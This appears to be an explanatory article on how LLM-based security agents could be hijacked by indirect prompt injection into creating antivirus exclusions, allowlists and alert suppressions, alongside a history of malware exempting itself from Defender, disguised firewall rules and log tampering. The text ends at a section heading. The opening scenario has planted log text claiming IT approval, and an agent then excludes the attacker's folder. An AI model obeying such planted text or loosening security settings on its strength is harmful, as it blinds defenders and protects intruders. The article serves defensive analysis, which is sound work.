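# Hijacked security agents that create allowlists, exclusions and suppression rules for attackers

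## What are security exemptions, and how could an AI agent be tricked into creating one?

A security exemption is a rule that makes a security tool skip, allow or suppress alerts about something. For example, an exemption can stop an antivirus scanner from checking a folder or let a particular address through a firewall. Security teams routinely create exemptions, mostly to stop false alarms, and some now let agents built on language models propose or make them.

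Suppose such an agent receives an alert about an unfamiliar program on an employee's laptop. It fetches the laptop's logs and finds a note that the company's IT department has approved the file. The attacker wrote this note and had the program insert it into the logs. The agent treats the note as true, concludes that the alert is false, and adds the program's folder to the list of places the scanner skips. Nobody has stolen a password, and each system has done what its settings allow.

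### Where exemptions act

Without the agent, that alert would have gone to a person in the security operations centre (SOC), the in-house or hired team that investigates and responds to alerts. The team relies on endpoint detection and response (EDR) software, which records activity on computers and servers and can stop it. A firewall controls which network connections may pass. Logs from all these sources go to a security information and event management (SIEM) system, which runs detection rules over them. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 2026) describes a detection rule as a standing query, a pattern that the system tests against every incoming log record.

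When an employee downloads and runs a program that tries to contact an outside server, the laptop first records the new file and process. A scanner then checks the file and blocks the program if it finds signs of malware, and a firewall can block the connection. Meanwhile, the records go to the SIEM, where detection rules check them for suspicious patterns and any match sends an alert to an analyst's queue. These steps overlap in real products, since an EDR tool can scan, block and raise alerts by itself, but each kind of exemption still applies at a recognisable step.

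| Stage | Exemption | Effect on the event |
|---|---|---|
| Recording | Lowered logging level (the setting for how much activity a system records) | The event leaves less trace, or none |
| Scanning | Exclusion | The endpoint tool does not scan or act on a given file, folder, process or address |
| Blocking | Allowlist entry | A named file, domain, address or sender passes a control that might have blocked it |
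| Rule matching | Edited detection policy (the settings for what a tool looks for, how sensitive it is and what it does on a match) | The event no longer counts as suspicious, or a match has milder consequences |
| Alerting | Suppression rule | The event matches and may stay on record, but raises no alert |

All of these are loosening changes, meaning that a defence sees, blocks or reports less after them than it did before. Microsoft Defender, the antivirus program that comes with Windows, has four types of exclusion, according to *You Can Run, but You Can’t Hide* by the security company Huntress. A path exclusion exempts a file or folder from both real-time and scheduled scans. Excluding a folder also excludes every sub-folder, according to Microsoft's *Configure and validate exclusions based on file extension and folder location*, so one entry can cover anything from a single file to a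 whole disk. An extension exclusion exempts every file of a given type from the same scans. A process exclusion stops real-time scanning of the files that a named program opens, and an address exclusion stops the inspection of network traffic arriving from a given address.

Files that Defender's antivirus skips because of an exclusion can still set off EDR alerts, according to the documentation of Velociraptor, a tool for investigating computers. Another product may also detect that the exclusion was added. Palo Alto Networks' *New addition to Windows Defender exclusion list* documents an alert for this, with a severity of "low". Lowering a system's logging level does wider damage than a scanning exclusion, because detection rules can only match what the system has recorded.

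Rule matching and alerting are easy to confuse, and practitioners use "suppression" for both. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran studied SigmaHQ, a public collection of detection rules to which practitioners from many organisations contribute. In December 2022, a maintainer changed a rule that detects the deletion of important scheduled tasks on Windows so that it no longer matched deletions by a machine account, as opposed to a person's account. The maintainer commented that Defender upgrades remove its tasks and add them again, which was causing false alarms. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran call this change an exclusion, but it effectively edits the detection policy, because the event no longer matches the rule. A suppression rule would have kept the match and dropped only the alert, so an investigator who grew suspicious later could have looked the match up.

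### Why honest teams create exemptions

Attacks are rare among the events on a network, so most alerts can be false even when the detector is good. If ten of 100,000 events belong to an attack, a detector that catches all ten and wrongly flags only 1% of the others will raise about 1,010 alerts, about 1,000 of them false.

Analysts' own accounts fit this arithmetic. For *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21 from seven SOCs. The figure in the title comes from one lead analyst, who said that 99% of the team's alarms were false but that they still had to look at them. On closer questioning, most of these alarms turned out to be what another interviewee called benign triggers, where the rule worked as designed but the activity it matched had a legitimate business reason. For example, rules that flag outdated versions of Java fire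 constantly at companies that knowingly run them. Another interviewee had a customer whose product name contained "drop table", which is also a database command that attackers use. Every sale set off a database attack alarm, and the analysts could not simply turn the rule off, because a real attack would look the same.

The sample was small and mostly British, and it recorded impressions rather than alert counts. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues analysed 115 million network alerts from 2018 to 2022 at the nine-person SOC of a US supercomputing centre. Between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts arrived each day. About 0.01% were related to successful attacks, at least 27% to failed attempts, and 49% were benign triggers. The proportions will differ elsewhere because this was one research institution with an unusually open network. The count also left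 out alerts from endpoint tools, so it understates the total load.

In the *SANS 2025 Detection and Response Survey* (Lemon, 2025), 73% of respondents named false positives as a main challenge in detecting threats, up from 64% a year earlier. A fifth said they encountered false positives "very frequently", which the survey defined as more than 80%, up from 13% the year before.

A team with a noisy rule has few good options. As Dhananjeyan and Kumaran explain, it can seldom remove the harmless software that causes the noise. Rewriting the rule takes a lot of work, and is often impossible when the log holds nothing that separates the harmless case from the harmful one. Lowering the severity doesn't reduce the number of alerts, and deleting the rule removes the protection. Exempting the one harmless program takes little work and leaves the rest of the rule in place, so each such exemption is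 usually sensible.

People rarely revisit exemptions. Over nine years of SigmaHQ's history, Dhananjeyan and Kumaran found 1,642 revisions that added exclusions to rules and 304 that removed them, a ratio of 5.4 to 1. They estimate that 86.7% of the additions were still in force three years later. Exclusions lasted just as long on rules that were the collection's only cover for a given attack technique, where a gap would matter most. SigmaHQ is a shared library and not a company's live system, so the ratio inside any one SOC could be higher or lower. They suggest that exclusions last because analysts review a rule when it fires, and an exemption stops it firing, which removes the signal that would have led someone to reconsider the exemption. That explanation would apply to any organization's exemptions, including one made for an attacker.

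Teams that distrust noisy tools also limit how those tools respond to a detection. Before the 2013 theft of customers' card data from the US retailer Target, the company had installed a detection product that could delete malicious files automatically. Alahmadi and colleagues say that Target's security staff had switched this function off, and that this was not unusual because most SOCs fear that an automatic response to a false alarm will disrupt the business. The product detected the malware and the alarm reached the SOC in Minneapolis, but nobody acted on it.

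### Security agents and planted text

Automation appeals to security teams because they have only a handful of people to handle tens of thousands of alerts a day. Crowley (2026) found in *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* that 79% of respondents used tools based on AI or machine learning, but only 36% had built them into a defined SOC workflow. Those figures cover everything from anomaly detectors to chatbots, not just security agents. A security agent is a language model that investigates alerts and can call security tools, sometimes to change their settings.

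The agent works in a loop. It receives an alert along with instructions from its operator, and the model produces a request, such as a search of the SIEM for other activity by the same program. Ordinary software runs the search and adds the results to the model's input, and the model then produces its next request. The loop ends with a verdict, a recommendation or, if the agent has permission, a changed setting. An assistant without that permission can give bad advice but can't change the setting itself.

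The model receives everything in the loop as text, including the operator's instructions and search results. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by planting text in data the model will read, hoping the model will act on it as an instruction. The attack is "indirect" because the attacker never communicates with the model.

Security work gives attackers many places to plant text that a model will read. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) points out that outsiders choose the content of many log fields, including the web address they request, the browser name they send and the username they type into a failed login. An attacker who poisons a web page has to wait for someone to retrieve it, whereas a security operations centre's own systems record the attacker's traffic and deliver it to the model as evidence. The same request can carry both the attack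 and the text meant to excuse it. The paper assumes an attacker with no account and no access to the internal network. Its experiments use an assistant that labels, summarises and recommends but has no tools to call, so they test whether planted text can influence a model's judgement, not whether it can change a setting.

Engineers can prevent SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command, because databases can take commands and data separately. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) argues that comparing prompt injection to this attack is misleading. A language model predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far. Developers train models to prioritize instructions and label data as data, but NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* describes these measures as attempts to impose the distinction on "a technology that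 inherently does not distinguish between the two". Prompt injection may therefore never have a complete fix like the one for SQL injection, according to NCSC comments in ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks*.

### The confused deputy

The underlying problem is much older than language models. The programmer Norm Hardy named it in *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, in a system directory called SYSX. Anyone who ran the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics on how people used the programming language and stored them in its own file in SYSX. To allow this, the staff gave the compiler a special permission, the "home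 files license", which let it write to files in its home directory.

The billing records were also in SYSX. A user learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. The operating system let the compiler open the file because the compiler held the licence, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records. The same request would have failed under the user's own authority.

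Hardy found it hard to say who was to blame. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct at first and became wrong only when someone gave the compiler the licence. Patching the compiler would not have helped much. It could not refuse every file in SYSX, because some users might have good reason to send output there. It could refuse the billing file by name, but the directory held other sensitive files, and someone would have to extend the list whenever a new one appeared. Hardy wrote that the compiler "serves two masters". It drew authority from both its licence and the user who ran it, and had no way to specify which authority applied to a particular file. A confused deputy is a program that is tricked into using its legitimate authority on behalf of someone who lacks that authority.

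Hardy's remedy was the capability, a token that both identifies a file and carries permission to write to it. The compiler would hold a token for the statistics file, and each user would give the compiler a token for the output file. A user with no right to the billing records would have no token for them.

The security agent plays the same role as the compiler. Its permission to edit exclusions corresponds to the compiler's home files licence, and both were granted for legitimate work: the agent clears false alarms, and the compiler kept statistics. The exclusion list corresponds to the billing file, the attacker to the user, and the note planted in the log to the file name. When the agent requests the change, the security product checks the agent's credentials, just as the operating system checked the compiler's, and finds them valid, although it would have refused the same request if the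 attacker had made it directly.

An AI agent is in a worse position than Tymshare's compiler was. Tymshare's user had an account and was filling in a field meant for users, whereas the author of a log entry may be a stranger whose words should carry no authority. The compiler's programmers also knew which writes served the user and which served the company, so they could attach the right token to each. A model's choice of action depends on all the text it has read, and no line of code separates the operator's wishes from the attacker's. This is why the NCSC calls the language model an "inherently confusable deputy" and, as The Record reported, holds that the traditional fixes for confused deputies do not carry over. The confusion may not be curable, but operators can still limit the agent's permissions, because an agent with no permission to edit exclusions cannot edit them, however badly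 an attacker has misled it.

### Mistakes, stolen accounts and manipulated agents

A harmful exemption can also come about without manipulation, when an analyst or an agent misjudges an alert. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) measures such errors in agents with the false-negative rate, the share of attack alerts that the agent wrongly dismisses. This rate matters because an agent that dismissed every alert would spare analysts all work but miss every attack. If an agent can turn its dismissals into exemptions, one wrong dismissal also applies to everything the exemption later matches.

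An intruder with a stolen administrator account can add a Defender exclusion directly, without persuading anyone. Adding one requires administrator rights, and malware with those rights has done it for years.

To manipulate an agent into creating an exemption, an attacker needs a way to get text in front of it, and the agent needs permission to make the change. This requires neither an error in ordinary work nor a stolen account, so remedies for those two causes do not prevent it. Stronger login checks protect administrators' accounts, but the manipulated agent has logged in properly. An agent with a low false-negative rate on ordinary alerts may still mishandle evidence that someone wrote to mislead it.

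An exemption that an attacker tricked the agent into creating can also be hard to recognise afterwards. The product's change log will record a permitted type of change by the agent's own account, just as it would if the agent had made an honest mistake. To tell the two apart, an investigator needs a record of where each piece of text the agent read came from and who could have written it.

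## How did attackers use exclusions and logging settings before AI agents?

Malware has been creating antivirus exclusions since at least 2019, when Gootkit added a Microsoft Defender path exclusion in one campaign, according to Huntress. Intruders have also put files in folders that were already exempt, opened holes in firewalls and switched off logging. In nearly all of these cases, the attacker first gained powerful rights on a machine and then made the change directly. Vendors designed their protection against that pattern.

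### Malware that exempts itself

Many of the known cases appear in ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques that the US non-profit MITRE maintains. Each entry describes one technique and lists the malware and groups that have used it. MITRE's *Disable or Modify Tools* (2026), the entry for interfering with security software, includes about ten programs that edit Defender's exclusion list.

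Malware programs differ in how much they exclude from security scans. Qbot, which began as a banking trojan, can add its own program files to the exclusion list. XLoader adds the path of its own executable, and StrongPity adds the folders it uses. BlackByte, a ransomware program, excludes every file with an .exe or .js extension, and Vidar, which steals passwords, excludes three types of program file. Raspberry Robin excludes the computer's whole main drive, as did the destructive program WhisperGate in 2022. Narrow exclusions resemble the ones IT departments create, but few departments have a good reason to exclude a whole drive.

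Other security tools have exclusion lists too. Ivanti Connect Secure, a device that lets remote staff into a company's network, has a built-in Integrity Checker that looks for altered files. In a campaign that MITRE calls Cutting Edge, intruders edited the checker's exclusion list. A backdoor called ZIPLINE can add itself to the same list so that the checker skips it.

The Gentlemen, a criminal operation that emerged in mid-2025, supplies ransomware to other criminals, who carry out the attacks. According to Microsoft's *The Gentlemen ransomware* (2026), the ransomware turns off Defender's real-time monitoring, excludes its own process and then excludes the whole C: drive, all before it encrypts any files. The process exclusion covers the victim's documents as the ransomware opens them, and the drive exclusion covers the ransomware's own file along with everything else on the drive. Both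 exclusions would still apply if someone turned monitoring back on.

*The Gentlemen (Ransomware) in Disguise* describes Huntress' investigation of two of the group's attacks in April and May 2026. At a shipping and transport company, an intruder logged in remotely with a stolen account and tried to run the encryption program, but Defender blocked it. Defender also blocked a script that tried to tamper with its exclusions. The intruder then used scheduled tasks to launch the program again, and a second copy ran through the client software for Configuration Manager, a Microsoft product for managing an organisation's computers. Defender detected that copy but failed to remove it, and the files were lost.

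At a construction company in May, Defender caught the first attempt again. This time the intruder disabled Defender, "blinded" it (Huntress's word) with exclusions, and redeployed the program. In both cases the company installed Huntress's software only after the attack, so the investigators had to rely on the surviving Windows logs. Those logs show the intruder's commands more clearly than they show which ones kept Defender from blocking the program.

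A ransomware program called Cephalus works in a different order, adding exclusions to Defender before disabling it. Huntress' *Cephalus Ransomware* covers two attacks, on 13 and 16 August 2025, in which intruders logged in through accounts without multi-factor authentication. In the attack that succeeded, the program first excluded a core Windows process, the Windows folder for temporary files and four file types, one of them the extension it gives to encrypted files. It then disabled Defender's functions and stopped its services. The last command turned real-time monitoring back on. Huntress doesn't explain why, but with the exclusions in place, a working Defender would have had much less to scan. In the other attack, Defender quarantined the ransomware before it could do any of this.

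### Why an exclusion is quieter than switching antivirus off

Huntress observes that turning Defender off completely is ideal for an attacker, but that adding an exclusion can be stealthier. A central console can show when an antivirus service has stopped. Microsoft gives security teams device health reports for this purpose and raises an alert when someone turns off Defender's protection. After an attacker adds an exclusion, the service keeps running, downloading updates and catching malware elsewhere on the disk. It still reports a healthy status because it is working as configured.

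MITRE recommends checking that every computer with EDR software is still reporting to the central console, and separately recommends looking for unexpected exclusion paths. A computer with a malicious exclusion would pass the first check. Some attackers fake a security tool's screen so that it appears to work normally, which MITRE catalogues as a separate technique, but an attacker who adds an exclusion doesn't need to do this.

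However, Microsoft has alerts for suspicious exclusions and for attempts to modify the exclusion list, and the blocked script at the shipping company shows that Defender can treat a burst of new exclusions as an attack in itself. Ransomware crews often accept the risk of detection because they need only enough time to encrypt the files. Stealth matters more for malware that has to stay in place for weeks, such as a password stealer or a spying tool.

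Huntress found that an attacker can also hide a new exclusion by turning on a Windows setting that hides the exclusion list from a computer's administrators. Microsoft recommends the setting because intruders who can't read the list can't learn which folders are exempt. The list remains readable in the registry, the database where Windows stores its settings, but an administrator who uses the normal query will not see it.

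### Using exclusions that already exist

Attackers can use an existing exclusion instead of adding one. MITRE's *Hide Artifacts* (2024) describes attackers who write their files to folders that antivirus software skips. Such folders are common because scanning can slow a busy server or interfere with an installation. Many exclusions name a fixed folder that is assumed to be safe, and some are defaults or otherwise well known, so an attacker may be able to guess them without seeing the victim's settings. Attackers can also search a machine for its exclusions and check that they work.

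In the one named case MITRE lists, Turla, a long-established espionage group, put installation files for its LunarWeb backdoor in folders already excluded from scanning. One case is little evidence of how often this happens, and the technique leaves fewer traces than most because it changes no settings and so can't trigger an alert about a changed setting. Investigators would have to notice an ordinary-looking file in a folder their tools don't scan.

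Intruders can therefore also use any exclusion that defenders created for legitimate reasons. The history of the SigmaHQ rules suggests that teams rarely remove exclusions, so the number available to an intruder tends to grow. An exclusion created for one attacker can also help another who finds it later.

### Firewall rules with innocent names

Attackers sometimes turn off a Windows computer's own firewall, but often they add one permissive rule and leave the rest alone. MITRE's *Disable or Modify System Firewall* (2026) lists several groups that do this so they can get back in later. According to reports from 2021 and 2022 that MITRE cites, Magic Hound added a rule named "Terminal Server" that let in Remote Desktop connections, which allow someone to control the computer from elsewhere. The HiddenFace backdoor, which researchers described in 2024, lets in connections through a rule named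 "Cortana", after Microsoft's voice assistant.

The firewall ignores these names when it applies the rules, so they help an attacker only if an administrator reading the list mistakes the rules for part of Windows. Attackers were therefore writing misleading text into security settings well before language models began to read those settings.

Other groups used the firewall to move traffic. APT28, a Russian group, broke into one target through nearby Wi-Fi networks and added rules to a victim's firewall to forward connections to the systems it wanted to reach. According to MITRE, APT38 created firewall exemptions for particular ports (the numbered channels that network services use), including port 443, which also carries ordinary encrypted web traffic.

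The Gentlemen's program enables Network Discovery, a built-in group of Windows firewall rules that makes other computers and shared drives visible, so that it can find more files to encrypt. Investigators have also seen it turn off the Windows firewall altogether.

### Interfering with logs

The crudest way to interfere with logging is to delete the logs. In both of the Gentlemen ransomware attacks that Huntress investigated, the intruders cleared the Windows Security, System and Application logs. Windows records the clearing of a log as an event, so the deletion was conspicuous. The intruders left several other logs intact, including a record of the PowerShell commands they had run, and Huntress used these to reconstruct much of the attack. The ransomware also has routines for deleting other records, such as the history of typed commands and Defender's diagnostic files, but the surviving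 records show that these routines don't always succeed.

Stopping a system from recording events leaves less evidence to recover. Salt Typhoon, a group known for breaking into telecommunications companies, disabled logging and stopped logs from being sent to the central systems that collect them. The tool JumbledPath can impair logging on every device along its route to a compromised machine. BOLDMOVE, a backdoor for Fortinet network-security equipment, can disable two of the services that write and forward the equipment's logs. Network devices are attractive targets for this because a device's own logs may be almost the only record defenders have of what passed through it.

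In cloud services, logging is an account setting, and anyone with sufficient permission in the account can reduce what it collects. The closest named case in MITRE's entry is TeamTNT, which removed Alibaba, Tencent and BMC monitoring software from cloud machines, though this is more like uninstalling antivirus than lowering a logging level.

Nearly all of these intruders turned logging off entirely. This can reveal them, and MITRE suggests that defenders look for logs that end abruptly. Selective interference is harder to notice. The group APT5 used a tool called CLEANPULSE to prevent certain log events while the rest of the system kept running, and APT41 hid its malicious processes from one of Windows' logging mechanisms. Both groups did this by altering running software, which takes considerable skill. Someone with permission to edit a logging policy could get a similar result by changing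 a setting.

None of the named cases in MITRE's entry involves an intruder who added a suppression rule to a SIEM or edited its detection rules. Investigators may not have found or published such cases. Another likely reason is that administrator rights on a laptop do not give access to the SIEM, which runs elsewhere and has its own accounts.

### How MITRE classifies these acts

ATT&CK groups techniques under tactics, which are the attacker's goals. Until April 2026, the Defense Evasion tactic covered both hiding from defences and breaking them. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) records that version 19, released on 28 April, split it into Stealth and Defense Impairment. The security company Elastic explains the consequences for its customers in *Remap detection rules to MITRE ATT&CK v19*. Stealth covers avoiding detection, and Defense Impairment covers disabling or breaking a defence. MITRE merged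 the old technique for impairing defences, T1562, and two of its sub-techniques into a new one, T1685, and renumbered the remaining sub-techniques.

| Act | Technique | Tactic |
|---|---|---|
| Adding an exclusion | T1685, Disable or Modify Tools | Defense Impairment |
| Putting a file in a folder that is already excluded | T1564.012, File/Path Exclusions | Stealth |
| Changing a Windows firewall rule | T1686.003, Windows Host Firewall | Defense Impairment |
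| Disabling or altering Windows event logging | T1685.001 | Defense Impairment |
| Disabling or altering cloud logging | T1685.002 | Defense Impairment |
| Clearing Windows event logs | T1685.005 | Defense Impairment |

The same exclusion can therefore fall under two tactics, depending on who created it. An attacker who adds a folder to the exclusion list impairs a defence, while one who uses a folder already on the list just hides from it. The distinction is useful because only adding a folder changes a setting that defenders can monitor.

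MITRE released version 20 of ATT&CK on 13 October 2026, and the October edition of MITRE's *Updates* (2026) lists no withdrawn techniques for company networks, so these numbers still apply. Older documents and detection rules may still use T1562. The Stealth tactic now uses TA0005, which was Defense Evasion's identifier. In stored alerts, TA0005 refers to whichever tactic it identified when the alert was created, so a search for it can return alerts for both.

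One of MITRE's examples suggests that T1685 would cover an exclusion that an attacker talks an agent into adding, although these definitions do not mention deceived agents. A group called Contagious Interview convinced its victims to turn off containers, which isolate a program from the rest of a computer, and to run the group's code without them. MITRE lists this under T1685 even though the victims made the change themselves.

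### Tamper protection and the management console

To counter malware with administrator rights, Microsoft's tamper protection locks certain settings even against administrators. According to Microsoft's *Protect security settings with tamper protection*, these include real-time protection, behaviour monitoring, updates and the automatic response to detected threats.

Tamper protection limits how security settings can be changed. On a home computer, according to Microsoft's *Prevent changes to security settings with Tamper Protection*, an administrator can still change the settings in the Windows Security app, but other apps can't. A script with administrator rights can't change them either. In an organisation, tamper protection accepts changes from a management service that the security team controls from a central console. The main one is Intune, Microsoft's cloud service for managing devices,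 and Configuration Manager is another.

Tamper protection was extended to exclusions later than to the other settings. Bregman (2023), in *Introducing tamper protection for exclusions*, called this one of the most requested additions. Once it is active, Defender applies only exclusions that arrive through Intune and ignores any that another process sets on the computer. Organisations that managed exclusions in other ways had to adapt because those exclusions no longer worked as before.

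Microsoft's tamper protection covers Defender exclusions only if the organisation manages the device through Intune alone or Configuration Manager alone, manages its exclusions in Intune, and turns on a setting that stops Defender from merging a computer's local exclusions with the organisation's. According to Microsoft's documentation, exclusions are not protected on a device managed through both services. Basic tamper protection can therefore be on while the exclusion list can still be changed locally.

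Microsoft warns that when tamper protection blocks a change to a protected setting, the change can still appear to succeed. This could fool an intruder's script, or lead a security agent working on the machine to report an exclusion that does not exist.

According to Microsoft's FAQ, a security team can apply new exclusions from Intune or Configuration Manager, its central management services, without disabling tamper protection. The same services can also exempt chosen devices from tamper protection entirely. However, Defender ignores changes to protected settings that come through Group Policy, an older Windows system that also distributes settings centrally across a network. Microsoft's restriction on Group Policy seems prudent, since criminals have used it to distribute The Gentlemen's ransomware.

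If an agent that can edit exclusion policies in Intune added an exclusion, tamper protection would therefore accept it as if the organisation had made it, and would then block attempts to change it on the computer. This is an inference from Microsoft's description of the routes, not the result of a test with an agent. If the agent can only run commands on the affected laptop, tamper protection should block it just as it blocks malware. An agent with access to the Defender portal might be able to turn tamper protection off for the whole organisation, but Microsoft says its account would need a role such as Security Administrator. The portal's switch also does not override a policy set in Intune.

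The BlackCat ransomware group used a stolen one-time password to enter a company's account on Sophos Central, the console for Sophos security products. The intruders had taken the password from the victim's password manager through a browser extension, according to SoS-VO's *BlackCat Ransomware Hits Azure Storage With Sphynx Encryptor*. SC Media's *New Sphynx encryptor used in ALPHV/BlackCat attacks against Azure Storage* reports that they then disabled Sophos's Tamper Protection and changed the security policies before encrypting the company's systems and cloud storage. They could switch off the protection from the console without having to defeat it because they were using a valid account.

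### What carries over to agents

An exclusion has the same effect whoever creates it, so malware in a folder excluded by an agent escapes scans just as it would if Qbot had added the entry. The agent's exclusion is quiet for the same reasons, and there is the same risk that a second attacker will find and use it. Plausible labels, like those of the firewall rules named after parts of Windows, can mislead a model as well as a person.

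Malware had to gain administrator rights on each machine before it could edit the exclusion list, but an attacker who manipulates an agent can use the permissions the agent already has. The Gentlemen's program, for example, can relaunch itself under SYSTEM, the most powerful Windows account, only if an administrator's account started it. In a 2025 campaign called Crypto24, criminals disabled a Trend Micro security product with the company's own maintenance tool. Trend Micro pointed out that the tool needs administrator permissions, so attackers cannot use it to gain initial access. Restricting what employees' accounts can do on their laptops is still worthwhile, but it does not limit an agent that changes the policy from the console.

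Hijacked agents may also let attackers add exclusions earlier in an attack. The DFIR Report's *Flash Alert* describes an intrusion in April 2026 that began when someone ran an installer disguised as a Microsoft utility. The intruders explored the network, stole administrators' credentials and spread to servers. On the third day they disabled Defender and added exclusions, then released The Gentlemen's ransomware across the whole network. Each step before the exclusions gave defenders a chance to notice the intrusion. An attacker who can get an agent to read their text might obtain the exclusion before taking most of those steps, but would still need a way to run programs, steal credentials and encrypt files.

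Malware is also more predictable than an agent. When malware has the necessary rights and nothing blocks it, its command adds the exclusion every time. An agent may ignore the planted text, recognise it as an attack or ask a person to approve the change.

Two of the older cases come closest to a manipulated agent. BlackCat could affect many computers through a security console, but it had to steal someone's access first. Contagious Interview relied on persuasion and needed no stolen account, but each victim could weaken only the computer they were using. An attacker who manipulated an agent with console access would need only persuasion, and the resulting change could apply to every computer the agent manages.

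## What does an attacker gain from a single exemption?

Some exemptions give an attacker almost nothing, while others can hide an intrusion from a whole company. The harm depends on what the exemption matches, how many machines it covers, how long it lasts, and which stage of defence it disables.

### What the exemption matches

The narrowest common exemption matches a file's hash, a fingerprint calculated from its contents. Any change to the file produces a different hash, so the exemption covers only one version of one program, and an attacker who updates the malware loses the benefit. Security teams have the same problem with legitimate software, which gives them an ordinary reason to choose a wider match. Elastic's *Trusted applications* warns that an entry based only on a hash may stop working when the application updates, and recommends combining the file's path with its signer, the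 company whose digital signature it carries.

A path exclusion matches a location, so an attacker who can write to an excluded folder can replace the malware as often as they like and add other tools beside it. In CrowdStrike's EDR product, Falcon, one asterisk after a folder's name covers the files in that folder, and two asterisks also cover all its sub-folders, according to a guide by the security company Red Canary. Another kind of pattern exempts every file with a given name, anywhere on the computer, so attackers can exempt a file by giving it that name.

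An exemption for a company's code signature can cover every program the company has signed. Attackers can rarely forge a signature, but Elastic warns that they can make a trusted program load a malicious library, a technique called side-loading. The malicious activity then appears to come from the trusted program.

A process exclusion can exempt more than the files a program opens. According to Microsoft, a Defender process exclusion on any operating system also stops Network Protection, which blocks connections to dangerous sites, from inspecting that program's traffic. Some products can also exempt any program that the excluded one starts. This is especially risky for general-purpose tools such as bash and Python, which run whatever script someone gives them. Red Canary's guide advises against excluding either from Falcon's monitoring.

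In Defender, an allowlist entry for a web address overrides Network Protection, the SmartScreen filter and the blocking of website categories, but antivirus can still scan a file downloaded from that address.

Exempting a whole detection rule frees the attacker from needing a particular file, folder or address. Defender can suppress every alert with a given title across an organisation, but its rules can also include narrower conditions. Splunk, which makes a SIEM, warns that one of its shortcuts for writing suppression rules might suppress everything if the user doesn't modify it.

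### How many machines, and for how long

Multiplying the number of machines an exemption covers by the number of days it lasts gives a rough measure of exposure, in machine-days of reduced protection. If the agent at a hypothetical firm with 4,000 computers excludes one file hash on one laptop for a day, the exposure is 1 machine-day. If it excludes a folder on every computer for 90 days, the exposure is 360,000 machine-days. Limiting that exclusion to the 40 computers in the finance department would reduce the exposure to 3,600.

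The wider choice is sometimes the default. Elastic applies a new trusted application to every computer running its endpoint software unless someone assigns it to a particular policy. Splunk lets users exclude a detection's results until a set date or indefinitely. If the firm forgot about its folder exclusion for three years, as maintainers seem to have done with most exclusions in SigmaHQ, the total would reach about 4.4 million machine-days.

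These figures measure opportunity, and an attacker may use very little of it. An intruder on one laptop benefits only from the exclusion on that laptop, and a ransomware crew may need only an hour. The measure also treats all computers alike, although one day of reduced protection on the server that manages everyone's passwords could do more harm than 90 days on a meeting-room computer. It doesn't reflect what the exemption matches either. Excluding one hash on every machine for 90 days also gives 360,000 machine-days, but exempts only one file. The measure also leaves out the defences that are still running, so it works best for comparing exemptions of the same kind.

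### What investigators can still recover

A suppression rule usually leaves the most complete record. Splunk still creates and stores suppressed results and counts them on its auditing dashboard, but its executive summary and SOC operations dashboards leave them out unless someone changes a setting. Throttling, a separate feature, stops Splunk from creating the result at all, so an investigator would have to search the underlying logs again.

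According to Microsoft, a Defender suppression rule can either resolve matching alerts automatically or hide them. Resolved alerts stay in the resolved section of the queue and on the device's timeline. Hiding alerts removes them from the dashboard, the device's page and the feeds that pass alerts to other software. A company that relies on those feeds to copy Defender alerts into a separate SIEM would have no copy of a hidden alert there. However, administrators can see the alerts associated with a rule and release those it has suppressed, so an investigator who finds the rule can recover them. A suppression rule also does not affect earlier alerts, including the one that led the agent to create it.

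Exclusions at the scanning stage vary more, even within a single product. The table compares settings from Red Canary's guide to CrowdStrike, Microsoft's guide to Defender on Linux, Elastic's comparison of endpoint settings, and Guardz's *Path Exclusion Modes in Detail*, which covers SentinelOne, an EDR product.

| Product and setting | What stops | What remains on record |
|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike: machine learning exclusion | Detection and blocking based on machine learning | The events |
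| CrowdStrike: sensor visibility exclusion | All detection and blocking for the excluded files | The process tree and file name, but not the file's hash |
| Defender on Linux: antivirus exclusion | Antivirus scanning and behaviour monitoring | EDR's view of the activity |
| Defender on Linux: global exclusion | Real-time antivirus and EDR | Nothing in EDR |
| Elastic: event filter | Central storage of matching events | Nothing in central storage, though the endpoint still checks for threats |
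| Elastic: trusted application | Scanning of the application's file | Process events only |
| SentinelOne: Performance Focus | Most monitoring of the process | No endpoint events for the process |

Without the hash in CrowdStrike's case, an investigator could see that a program ran, its name and what started it, but could not use those records to check the file against lists of known malware or search other computers for copies. If the attacker had deleted the file, investigators might never identify it.

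An event filter can also affect detection rules that nobody has edited. The endpoint software still blocks threats, but Elastic's *Event filters* warns that a rule may not raise an alert if the filter removes too many of the events the rule needs. An agent that creates a filter to save storage could therefore stop a rule from alerting by accident.

A setting's name can also understate its effect. SentinelOne's mildest mode is called "Suppress Alerts", but it also stops the product from acting on threats in the excluded path. In Defender on Linux, an exclusion added from the command line without a stated scope affects only antivirus, but one added to the configuration file without a scope is global, according to a note in Microsoft's sample file. An upgrade can also change the effect. Up to version 9.1, Elastic raised alerts when a trusted application behaved like ransomware, but version 9.2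 turned those detections off. An old entry would presumably exempt more after the upgrade, even though nobody had changed it.

Investigators cannot recover an event that no system recorded. In Amazon's cloud, AWS, a service called CloudTrail records account activity, and customers can set up a "trail" to store those records long term. When someone stops a trail, the existing logs survive and late records of earlier events can still arrive, according to AWS's *Turning off logging for a trail*, but the trail records nothing that happens afterwards. AWS also keeps a 90-day event history of management actions, such as changes to settings, which would help to show who stopped the trail. That history leaves out "data events", such as someone reading a stored file, so an investigator might learn that an intruder turned logging off without learning which files they took.

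### Why a standing rule is worse than one wrong verdict

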